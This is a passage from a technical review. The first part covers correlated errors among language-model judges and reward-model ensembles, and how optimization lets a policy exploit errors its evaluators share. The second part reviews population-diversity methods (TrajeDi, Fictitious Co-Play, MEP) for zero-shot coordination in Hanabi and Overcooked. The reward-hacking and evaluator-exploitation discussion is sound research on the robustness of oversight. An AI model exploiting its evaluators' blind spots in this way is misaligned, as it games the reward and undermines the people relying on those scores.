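The effective number is 3 in every row. The rate of total failure matters because when all the members are wrong, voting or any other method of picking one of their answers will also be wrong.

Chen attributes total failures to a few questions that every model fails on. Suppose all models fail on 5% of questions and fail independently 20% of the time on the rest. The correlation between any two models is then only 0.17, and ten models are equivalent to four independent ones. Yet all the models still fail on that 5% of questions, however many the developer adds.

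Chen looked for questions that every model gets wrong, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition maths questions, or 5.2%. Chen then estimated this rate from the pairwise correlations alone, assuming that each model has a normally distributed hidden score on every question and fails when the score is too low. The estimate was 2.3% when the correlations were fitted to every pair. A simpler version that used only the average correlation was accurate for pairs of models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Questions that every model fails are rare, so the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4 times.

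When graduate-level science questions were in multiple-choice form, each was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options from 79 of them, all the models failed on ten of the 79. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If fifty models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a million. Five language models graded the free answers, so some of the ten failures may be grading errors.

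Reward modelling has a close equivalent of total failure, in which every ensemble member scores a bad answer above a good one. Of the common ways to combine scores, only a penalty on disagreement can then reverse the order, and only if the members disagree more about the bad answer's score than about the good one's. With more than two answers, averaging can sometimes pick the good one. For example, if three members each overrate a different bad answer but all rank the good answer second, the good answer can have the highest mean score.

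### An audit of real reward models

Lower correlation can help when the members are about equally accurate. On the harder questions, Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 in the mixed group and 0.80 in the single-model group. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. Chen also formed every possible group of three from the 15 models, regardless of accuracy. The majority votes of these groups averaged 10 points below the best member, because the weaker models could outvote it.

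Afrin and Shihab examined actual reward models in a best-of-n search over 32 answers. Their first audit used members built on three base models: DeBERTa (an older and smaller language model), Gemma and Mistral. They used a separate Llama-based reward model as the standard of quality. A panel of four, two of them DeBERTa models, was worth about 1.5 independent members, whichever of two small models wrote the answers.

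The panel overrated its chosen answers by a third less than a single DeBERTa model did with one writer, and by almost half less with the other. The quality lost by missing the best answer fell by only 10% and 16%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of panel size, because the larger panel also contained different models. The figure of 1.5 is also uncertain, because noise in the Llama-based standard would make it too low and errors the standard shares with the panel would make it too high.

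The second audit avoided both problems. Afrin and Shihab tested every possible panel of five reward models on 320 grade-school maths problems whose answers a program can check. They reserved 120 of the problems for the final comparison. The table shows how often each rule chose a correct answer with all five members available.

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single member, chosen on other problems | 9 |
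| CARE, which estimates shared influences on the scores | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the members' error covariances | 13 |

A perfect selector would have found 44 correct answers. Three of the rules beat the mean by a single problem, but none of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. Averaging all five members raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single member, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

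This test is narrow because it covers one arithmetic task and the 360-million-parameter model that wrote the answers was correct in only 3% of its attempts. A stronger model would give the reward models more good answers to choose from, and more plausible bad ones. Afrin and Shihab draw no conclusion about mixed families, because both two-member panels in the first audit contained only DeBERTa models.

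Extending the test to open-ended questions would be difficult. Afrin and Shihab scored answers with two outside reward models from different families, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A panel judged on open-ended prompts could therefore look good or bad depending on which model served as the standard.

Wang and colleagues fitted a pool's weights to a small set of questions with known answers. They allowed negative weights, so a model that tends to favor wrong answers lowers the scores of the answers it prefers. They report that this reduced reward hacking on maths and visual questions.

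### From voting to optimization

Kohli, Kim and Chen all tested models on fixed sets of questions. But when a reward model is used in training, optimization keeps pushing the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Afrin and Shihab's search over 32 answers is a mild version of this, with a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats. They also trained policies in a small pilot, but with only three seeds, the results were inconclusive.

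The finding that judges from different developers share errors should also apply to reward-model ensembles, and optimization makes those errors more harmful. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers are bad ones that every ensemble member rates above any good answer. A single answer is rarely one of these, but a set of 32 contains at least one about 81% of the time, and a search for the highest-rated answer will then choose a bad one. Training can also make such answers more common.

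The effective numbers transfer less well. Kohli's effective number of 2.18 describes errors across different questions, whereas a search compares answers to the same question. Judges that struggle with the same topics may still overrate different answers within a topic. Optimization can also change the correlation between the judges' errors by producing answers unlike those in the test. So 2.18 can't simply be used in the bound on how much a search can overrate the answer it selects.

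A policy benefits when evaluators approve a bad answer, not when they reject a good one, so the kind of error matters as well. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that the errors of some pairs of models are more strongly correlated when the item under review is bad. Averaging the correlation over good and bad items would understate the risk from such a pair.

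The best single judge's success on fixed questions is a weak argument for training against one evaluator. An error peculiar to that judge may barely lower its score on a fixed test, but a policy can learn to exploit it. In the second audit, the best single member overrated its choices by clearly more than the mean of all five did, although the two did not clearly differ in correct answers. A panel may therefore be harder to exploit than its best member even if it votes no better.

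The evaluators' similarity to the policy may also matter. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A policy from the evaluator's own family may therefore start with mistakes that the evaluator tends to miss.

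Goel and colleagues also found a benefit from dissimilar models in training. They used 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, training the larger model in each pair on labels from the smaller one. The larger model improved more when its mistakes differed from the smaller one's, though the relationship was much weaker after they accounted for the difference in accuracy. The larger models learned to imitate labels rather than search for high scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing a dissimilar evaluator would reduce exploitation.

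## Partners trained to produce different trajectories

A developer who mixes models from different companies still leaves it to chance whether their errors differ. Researchers on cooperative games have tried a more direct approach by rewarding partners during training for behaving differently. In *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) write that Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), the 2021 method of Lupu and colleagues, was the first to use diversity for zero-shot coordination.

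An agent trained by self-play meets only the situations that its own behavior produces. A new partner can lead it into other situations, and Lupu and colleagues attribute low cross-play scores to this. They therefore train an agent with partners that produce different trajectories. A trajectory is the ordered record of every situation and action in one game. Earlier measures of diversity generally compared how agents act in a given state, which states they reach, or which combinations of state and action they produce. Lupu and colleagues compare trajectories because a player with incomplete information has to act on everything it has seen so far.

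### The population loss

TrajeDi trains $n$ partners and their common best response, BR, at the same time. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i) + J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big) + J(\mathrm{BR},\mathrm{BR}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\right].$$

The term $J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)$ is the return when the best response plays with partner $i$. The self-play return, $J(\pi_i,\pi_i)$, keeps each partner competent. Without this term, partners could become different by playing badly. The last term measures diversity, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

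Xue and colleagues contrast this joint training with two-stage methods such as Fictitious Co-Play, which train the partners first and the best response afterwards. In joint training, the partners also adapt to the best response. If $\alpha$ is zero, every term in the loss can reach its best value when all $n+1$ agents play identically, so the loss does not encourage the partners to differ.

### Measuring the difference between trajectories

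The diversity term builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write $P(\tau \mid \pi_i)$ for the probability that partner $i$ produces trajectory $\tau$, and $\bar P(\tau)$ for the average of these probabilities over all the partners. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\left[\log\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi_i)}{\bar P(\tau)}\right].$$

It measures how easily an observer could tell from one game which partner had played. It is zero if the partners behave identically. Its maximum for $n$ partners is $\log n$, or about 0.69 for two, reached when no two partners produce the same trajectory. Chance events in the game, such as the order of a deck of cards, affect the numerator and denominator equally and cancel, so only the partners' action probabilities matter.

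In a long game, two partners can reach the maximum by always differing in one irrelevant action. Lupu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For each step $t$ of a game with $T$ steps, they multiply the probabilities of all the partner's actions, but give actions further from $t$ less influence:

$$\delta_{i,t}(\tau) = \prod_{t'=1}^{T}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}.$$

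With $\bar\delta_t$ for the average over partners, the diversity term is

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}\right].$$

When $\gamma = 1$, every action counts fully at every step, and the formula reduces to the ordinary divergence over whole trajectories. When $\gamma = 0$, only the action at step $t$ counts, so the formula averages the differences between single actions.

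Suppose two partners play a game of 100 steps. In the first step, one waves its left hand 99% of the time and the other waves its right hand 99% of the time. After that they act identically. The table compares this pair with a second pair whose members favor different actions, with the same probabilities, in all 100 steps.

| γ | Different in the first step only | Different in every step |
|---|---|---|
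| 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.64 |

At $\gamma = 1$, the wave earns 92% as much as a completely different way of playing, so there is little incentive to learn anything more. At $\gamma = 0$, it earns 1% as much.

The discount factor does not help when a trivial difference lasts the whole game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together and can take many routes to do the same job. Two partners on different routes may differ at most steps, as in the right-hand column, although a teammate could treat them alike. The measure still counts them as different because it does not take the game's reward into account.

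Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. Their team includes all four people who developed TrajeDi for the 2021 conference paper. They describe a humanoid robot that could satisfy such a measure by wiggling a finger at some point in each walk, without learning a different way to walk.

### The ten-by-ten game by hand

Lupu and colleagues demonstrate the method in a game with a single move. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column, neither seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number where the row and column meet. Dots stand for zero.

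$$\begin{bmatrix}
1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
\cdot & \cdot & 1 & .02 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
\cdot & \cdot & .02 & 1 & .02 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
\cdot & \cdot & \cdot & .02 & 1 & .02 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
\cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & .02 & 1 & .02 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
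\cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & .02 & 1 & .02 & \cdot & \cdot \\
\cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & .02 & 1 & .02 & \cdot \\
\cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & .02 & 1 & .02 \\
\cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & .02 & 1
\end{bmatrix}$$

Ten combinations give the full reward of 1, and any of them is optimal in self-play. Column 1 gives this reward with two different rows, while every other column gives it with at most one.

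When the best response has two partners, who choose rows 3 and 5, column 3 pays 1 with the first and nothing with the second, for an average of 0.5. Column 5 also averages 0.5, and column 4 averages only 0.02. If the partners choose the adjacent rows 3 and 4, the best average is 0.51. But if they choose rows 1 and 2, column 1 pays 1 with both.

The next table shows the loss for these cases, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. Each partner can also play as player 2, picking the column that corresponds to its row. With two partners, the loss contains five returns of at most 1 each.

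| Partners' rows | Best column | Average with partners | Sum of five returns | Diversity | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 3 or 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.69 | 4 + 0.69α |
| 3 and 4 | 3 or 4 | 0.51 | 4.02 | 0.69 | 4.02 + 0.69α |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.69 | 5 + 0.69α |

Only partners on rows 1 and 2 achieve both the highest returns and the highest diversity, so for any positive $\alpha$ the objective is highest when the partners split between those rows and the best response picks column 1. Without the diversity term, nine columns tie. As player 1, the best response can pick row 1 or row 2 because its partner will pick column 1, so best responses from separate runs always score 1 together.

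The difference between rows 1 and 2 is trivial in the Overcooked sense, because player 2 should do the same thing against both. The diversity term therefore moves the whole population to the one convention in which a partner can vary its play without lowering the score, rather than teaching the best response to handle two conventions. In a long game, nearly every convention probably leaves some room for harmless variation, so the term may not favor any one of them. A method that chose partners that fail with each other would reject this pair, since each scores 1 with the other.

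The weight $\alpha$ matters more when no convention gives partners such room to differ. Without row 2, two partners would have to give up at least 0.98 points of return to become fully different. With $\alpha$ above about 1.4, doing so would still raise the objective, and the best response couldn't satisfy both partners at once.

Other-play could also solve this game, but only if someone supplied the game's symmetries. Reversing the order of rows 3 to 10 and columns 3 to 10 leaves the payoffs unchanged, so an agent trained under random relabeling would score at most 0.51 on those rows and 1 with column 1. TrajeDi finds the same answer without needing the symmetries. Lupu and colleagues considered the two methods compatible and expected to use them together in larger games.

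### Fifty populations of two

Lupu and colleagues trained 50 populations of two partners with the diversity term, each with its own best response. For comparison, they trained 50 best responses to populations trained without the term and 50 individual agents. All three groups learned to score 1 in self-play, and the diverse populations did so fastest, perhaps because the term encouraged exploration.

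In cross-play, the best responses to diverse partners also scored 1. The other two groups scored only slightly above chance (0.103 in this game) and did not differ significantly from each other, so training with two partners was no better than training alone.

Lupu and colleagues suggest that the rewards of 0.02 draw agents away from column 1. Against a random player 2, rows 4 to 9 are worth 0.104 on average and rows 1 and 2 only 0.100. But column 1 is worth 0.2 against a random player 1, about twice as much as any other column, so this explanation seems incomplete.

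Training the partners separately, so that they couldn't copy one another, would not have solved the problem. If each were equally likely to settle on any of the nine useful columns, two partners would choose different columns eight times out of nine. The best response would then adopt one partner's column and do no better with unfamiliar partners.

A larger pool doesn't guarantee success either. With one partner on each of the ten rows, column 1 would average 0.2 and be the clear choice. But if separate training reached each of the nine columns equally often, rows 1 and 2 together would get only one ninth of the partners. Column 1 would then average 0.111, slightly less than the 0.116 for columns 4 to 9. The result depends on which conventions the training method tends to find, and adding seeds doesn't change those tendencies.

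In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on a game with 50 rows and 50 columns. With populations of two, every method, including TrajeDi, did well in self-play but dropped sharply in cross-play. However, they built the game by placing five shifted copies of the small game along the diagonal, and each copy contains a column that suits two rows. The larger game therefore has at least five solutions that the diversity term favors equally, and nothing leads separate runs to the same one.

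### The results in Hanabi

Lupu and colleagues also tested the method in the card game Hanabi. The poster for their conference paper gives these average scores out of 25.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Individual agents | 24.24 ± 0.02 | 23.65 ± 0.06 |
| Best response to a pool without the diversity term | 24.17 ± 0.04 | 23.66 ± 0.07 |
| Best response to a pool with the diversity term | 24.22 ± 0.01 | 24.09 ± 0.02 |

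The pool alone raised the cross-play score by 0.01 points, far less than the margins of error. With the diversity term, the score was another 0.43 points higher. The conference paper's abstract also reports an improvement over both the individual agents and the pool without the term.

All the agents in the table had already trained with other-play, which removed most of their incompatible habits. The individual agents lost only 0.59 points when they moved from self-play to cross-play, so no pool could have added much more than that. TrajeDi recovered about three-quarters of the loss. The result doesn't show how well diversity would work on agents with stronger private conventions.

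Hui and colleagues (2025) reported less favorable results for TrajeDi. In two-player Hanabi, they trained it with five partners that shared most of one network, which saves memory. Its cross-play score was 15.95 ± 2.47, compared with 14.94 ± 0.67 for other-play and 3.96 ± 0.49 for self-play. With 40 outside partners from four ordinary self-play methods, TrajeDi scored 14.13 ± 3.20 and other-play scored 13.48 ± 0.19. TrajeDi is clearly better than self-play in cross-play, but in both tests its lead over other-play is smaller than the uncertainty in TrajeDi's score.

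In the five-player setting, TrajeDi's cross-play score rose from 6.08 with two partners to 9.91 with five partners, then fell to about 9 with eight or fifteen. So a larger pool can help, up to a point, when something keeps its members different.

Hui and colleagues removed the diversity term from their own method, which uses a different formula from TrajeDi's, and tracked how often two partners chose the same action in the same situation. The rate quickly rose to nearly 100%. Scores during training stayed high, so the problem became visible only when the agents played with unfamiliar partners. Raising the term's weight to ten times its normal value did not make the partners more diverse, and it made them play worse.

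Agents can achieve high cross-play scores in Hanabi without training in a population. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play with an unusually large reward for acting unpredictably and, after training, had each agent always take its most likely action. Agents from different seeds then cooperated almost perfectly, and did so better than agents trained with the specialized methods in the comparison. They also prove that with a large enough reward of this kind, every run of an idealized version of the training reaches the same policy, which treats interchangeable parts of the game alike. But that policy can be poor, and in Yokai, another card game, it was extremely poor.

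TrajeDi is still used as a component. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a separate TrajeDi population for each of several versions of the reward, then has the resulting best responses vote on each action. The agents therefore differ because of their rewards as well as the diversity term.

### Seeds, names and behavior

A finetune ensemble of reward models resembles the Hanabi pool without the diversity term, because both rely on separate training runs to make their members differ. Separate runs added almost nothing in Hanabi, but Eisenstein and colleagues found modest gains from finetune ensembles of reward models. One likely reason is that the Hanabi agents had few habits of their own left after other-play, whereas each reward model still had its own errors that averaging could reduce.

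Xue and colleagues note that differences caused by random starting points can fade as training continues. TrajeDi counteracts this with a diversity term that acts throughout training. A developer who collects finished reward models can only choose among the differences that remain after training.

TrajeDi also measures what partners do, regardless of where they came from. Kohli's judges came from seven developers and still shared many errors, so knowing who developed each judge is a poor substitute for measuring its behavior. For reward models, we would compare the scores they give to answers. But scores, like routes through a kitchen, can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, adding a constant to all of one member's scores on a prompt makes them look different from the other members' scores without removing any error that a policy could exploit.

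## Partners trained for maximum entropy

Fictitious Co-Play, from the same year as TrajeDi, has no diversity term. It varies the partners by using separate random seeds and including copies saved earlier in training. This requires almost no extra computation, yet it produced agents that worked well with people. The saved copies seem to be the main reason for that success.

### What unfinished partners add

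In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the method in Overcooked, where two cooks fill a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and deliver it, and both earn the same reward. They trained 32 agents by self-play and kept three copies of each: the untrained network, a copy that had reached half of its final reward, and the finished agent. They then froze all 96 copies and trained a new agent as a common best response to them, with partners drawn at random. Because the frozen partners could not change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

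Agents with different seeds may settle on different habits, such as whether two cooks who meet in a narrow passage each step to their own left or to their own right. The saved copies vary in skill.

Strouse and colleagues tested what each kind contributed. The table shows average deliveries per game across five kitchens. The human proxy is a network that imitates recordings of people playing. The varied designs differ in width and in whether they have a memory.

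| Test partner | All saved copies | Finished agents only | All copies, varied designs | Finished agents only, varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the unfinished copies cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. Deliveries with untrained partners fell even more, which is less surprising because the full pool already contained similar agents. Removing the copies also shrank the pool from 96 partners to 32, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of skill from the effect of pool size. Varying the network design helped only when the unfinished copies were missing.

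Fully trained agents may take different routes through the kitchen, but they all do their share of the work. An agent that trains only with them can learn to wait for the next tomato or dish, because one always arrives. A partly trained partner may block the way or never fetch a dish, so the agent gets more reward by going around it or doing the job itself. Training partners from more seeds adds competent partners but doesn't give the agent this experience. A finetune ensemble of reward models has no equivalent of the partly trained partners, because all its members are fully trained.

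Like the unfinished partners, people often stood still. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a shuffled series of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries than teams with self-play agents, agents from a group that had trained together, or agents that had trained with an imitation of human players. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others. Removing the unfinished partners from training significantly lowered the agent's score with people too.

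The agent's behavior fits this explanation. It used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one pot. It also spent more of the game moving, which suggests that it got stuck behind its partner less often.

Later work also suggests that skill contributes to variety among partners. In *PECAN*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2023) created new partners by averaging the action probabilities of existing ones with random weights. Mixing agents of similar skill produced more varied behavior than mixing agents from the whole population.

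Strouse and colleagues warned that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large pool. They suggested rewarding diversity directly, as TrajeDi does.

### Rewarding unpredictability

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, kept the saved copies and added such a reward. Their method, usually shortened to MEP, relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an agent's next action is:

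$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

Entropy is zero for an agent that always takes the same action, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. For $n$ partners in a given situation, Zhao and colleagues define population diversity as

$$\mathrm{PD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_j).$$

The first term is the partners' average entropy, and the second is the average KL divergence between pairs. The second term is awkward to maximize because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, and the divergence is infinite if one partner never takes an action that another sometimes takes.

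Zhao and colleagues therefore maximize the entropy of the mean policy $\bar\pi$, which averages the partners' action probabilities. It is a lower bound on population diversity. To see why, combine each partner's entropy with its divergences from the others:

$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\pi_j(a) \;\ge\; -\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\log\bar\pi(a) = H(\bar\pi).$$

The inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The bound takes only one pass through the population to compute, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions.

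During training, the algorithm picks one partner at random and lets it play with a copy of itself. At each step the partner receives

$$r(s,a) - \alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $r$ is the game's reward and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. An action to which the mean policy gives a probability of 90% earns a bonus of $0.11\alpha$, and one with a probability of 10% earns $2.3\alpha$. Each partner therefore gains by doing what the population rarely does, provided that it doesn't lose too much of the game's reward.

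### Why random play also scores highly

A partner can also raise the entropy of the mean policy by acting at random. The table shows this for two partners who can go left or right.

| Partners' chances of going left | Average entropy of each partner | Difference between partners | Entropy of the mean policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
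| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. The difference between partners is their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which TrajeDi is based on. Two partners who choose actions by coin toss behave identically, yet they score as highly as two partners with opposite habits. In the last three rows, both actions earn the same bonus, so the bonus does not push coin-tossing partners toward different habits.

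The game's reward can give a partner a reason to keep a fixed habit. If a partner scores 1 for choosing the same side as its copy and 0 otherwise, always choosing the same side earns 1, while tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average. But when an action hardly matters, as when both cooks are waiting for soup, acting randomly doesn't lower the score. A video by Zhao and colleagues shows both effects. Partners trained with the entropy bonus followed more varied routines, and one of them dropped an onion in a random spot.

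Zhao and colleagues also measured the entropy of the mean policy for populations of five. They used a weight of 0.01 in four kitchens and 0.04 in Forced Coordination, where the cooks must pass items across a counter that separates them.

| Kitchen | No bonus | Weight used | Weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
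| Forced Coordination | 0.97 | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.79 |

Overcooked has six actions, so the entropy of the mean policy can be at most $\log 6$, or 1.79. In Counter Circuit, the heaviest bonus therefore made the mean policy almost completely random. Differences between five partners can contribute at most $\log 5$, or 1.61, so some of that entropy must come from randomness in the individual partners' policies. At the weight Zhao and colleagues used, the bonus changed the entropy very little except in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

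### More practice with difficult partners

Once the population is ready, MEP trains a common best response with it. If every partner appears equally often, the agent can raise its average return by doing very well with the easy ones and neglecting the rest. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the partners by the agent's current return with them, giving the highest rank to the partner with the lowest return. The chance of drawing partner $i$ is

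$$p_i = \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j}\mathrm{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ all partners are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the agent trains more and more with its worst partner, and the goal approaches

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_i\, J(\pi,\pi_i).$$

This is the counterpart of the minimum rule for reward models. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3. With 15 partners (three saved copies of each of five agents), the hardest third would then appear in 79% of the practice games.

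A low return can mean that the agent has not yet learned to work with a partner or that no agent could work with that partner, and the ranking does not distinguish between the two. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, the agent may play many practice games with an untrained partner and learn little from them.

### Results with a human proxy and with people

In the ten-by-ten matrix game from the TrajeDi experiments, best responses to an MEP population learned to cooperate with one another faster than best responses to a TrajeDi population, even after Zhao and colleagues had tried many settings for TrajeDi.

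They next paired agents with a human proxy in the five Overcooked kitchens, using five seeds per method. MEP earned the highest average reward in every kitchen, ahead of self-play, TrajeDi, Fictitious Co-Play and a version that maximized population diversity directly. For TrajeDi, they used the best of three discount factors, $\gamma = 1$. At that setting, one trivial difference between agents can largely satisfy TrajeDi's diversity objective.

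Population size complicates the comparison with Fictitious Co-Play. MEP and TrajeDi used five agents, while Fictitious Co-Play used ten because it had done worse with five. MEP outperformed it with half as many agents. But Strouse and colleagues had used 32 agents for Fictitious Co-Play, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare MEP with a population that large. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark, compared the two methods at equal population sizes of 12, 24 and 36.

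Zhao and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. It worked best with the human proxy when they kept both the entropy bonus and the extra practice with difficult partners. The bonus changed the final entropy very little in some kitchens, so it may have helped partly by making the partners explore more during training.

Playing with people recruited online, the MEP agent earned the highest average reward over the five kitchens and did about as well as two people playing together. Each participant played with only one kind of agent. The self-play figures came from an earlier study with the same procedure, but the TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play figures were new. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a circular path, the MEP agent carried soup in either direction depending on where the person stood, while the self-play agent always went the same way.

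### A guarantee for partners close to the pool

Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will do reasonably well with a new partner if that partner acts almost like someone in the training population. They call a person's policy $\pi_H$ $\varepsilon$-close to a training partner $\pi_i$ if, for every action in every situation,

$$\left|\frac{\pi_H(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a\mid s)} - 1\right| < \varepsilon.$$

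At each step, the person is then at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely as the training partner to take any given action. Over a game of $T$ steps, every possible course of play is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ times as likely with the person. If rewards are never negative, the return obeys

$$J(\pi_A,\pi_H) > (1-\varepsilon)^T J(\pi_A,\pi_i) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^T C,$$

where $\pi_A$ is the trained agent and $C$ is its lowest return with any member of the population. The two halves of MEP each have a role here. Diversity makes it more likely that some partner is close to the person, and practice with difficult partners raises $C$.

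The guarantee is very weak for a long game. The Overcooked tests lasted 400 steps, so if every probability matches to within 1%, the bound is only 2% of $C$. A match to within 0.1% raises it to 67%, but a training partner is unlikely to match a stranger that closely. $C$ may also be close to zero in Forced Coordination if the population includes an untrained partner. The first inequality still gives a useful bound in that case when the person resembles a skilled partner.

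Cooperation also doesn't require a person to be close to a training partner in this sense. Someone who takes a different route to the same pot may be far from every training partner by this definition and still be easy to work with. The agents' success with people therefore can't be attributed to the guarantee. In practice, it depends on whether the agent learned suitable responses by training with the population.

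### How the two methods compare now

The two methods rank in the opposite order in some recent tests. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained each method with ten seeds and paired agents from different runs. Their method, state blocking, penalizes partners for entering chosen situations, so they have to find other ways to do the task. The table gives the cross-play scores.

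| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 160 |

Both older methods still do much better than self-play, but Fictitious Co-Play leads MEP in all four kitchens. This doesn't directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, who tested agents with a human proxy. MEP's agents scored only 38 in Forced Coordination even when paired with themselves, so their low score there is mostly because they were poor at the task, not because of incompatible habits.

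Both methods did much worse in a game where four agents must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to divide the goals, and each training run can settle on a different one. All the methods scored above 940 in self-play, but in cross-play Fictitious Co-Play fell to 236 and MEP to 128, while state blocking stayed at 957. A pool drawn from separate seeds evidently covered too few of the possible divisions. State blocking also did best with 40 human participants in all five kitchens, though Kang and colleagues had tuned it separately for each environment.

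In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. Their method scored significantly higher than the other five, including Fictitious Co-Play and MEP. It builds its partner pool from different seeds and saved copies, as Fictitious Co-Play does. The main differences from Fictitious Co-Play are that the partners and agent train in many generated kitchens, and that the agent also learns to predict what will happen next.

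Zhang and colleagues measured how much eight partners from each method differed, using a Jensen-Shannon divergence that excludes each partner's own randomness. The average over all five kitchens was 0.336 for MEP and 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, so the entropy bonus added little to the diversity that separate seeds produced. In Forced Coordination, MEP's partners were less varied than Fictitious Co-Play's, at 0.200 against 0.281, and the two most similar had a divergence of only 0.005. They suspect that the partners converged on a few conventions, but two partners that both acted almost at random would also have a low divergence.

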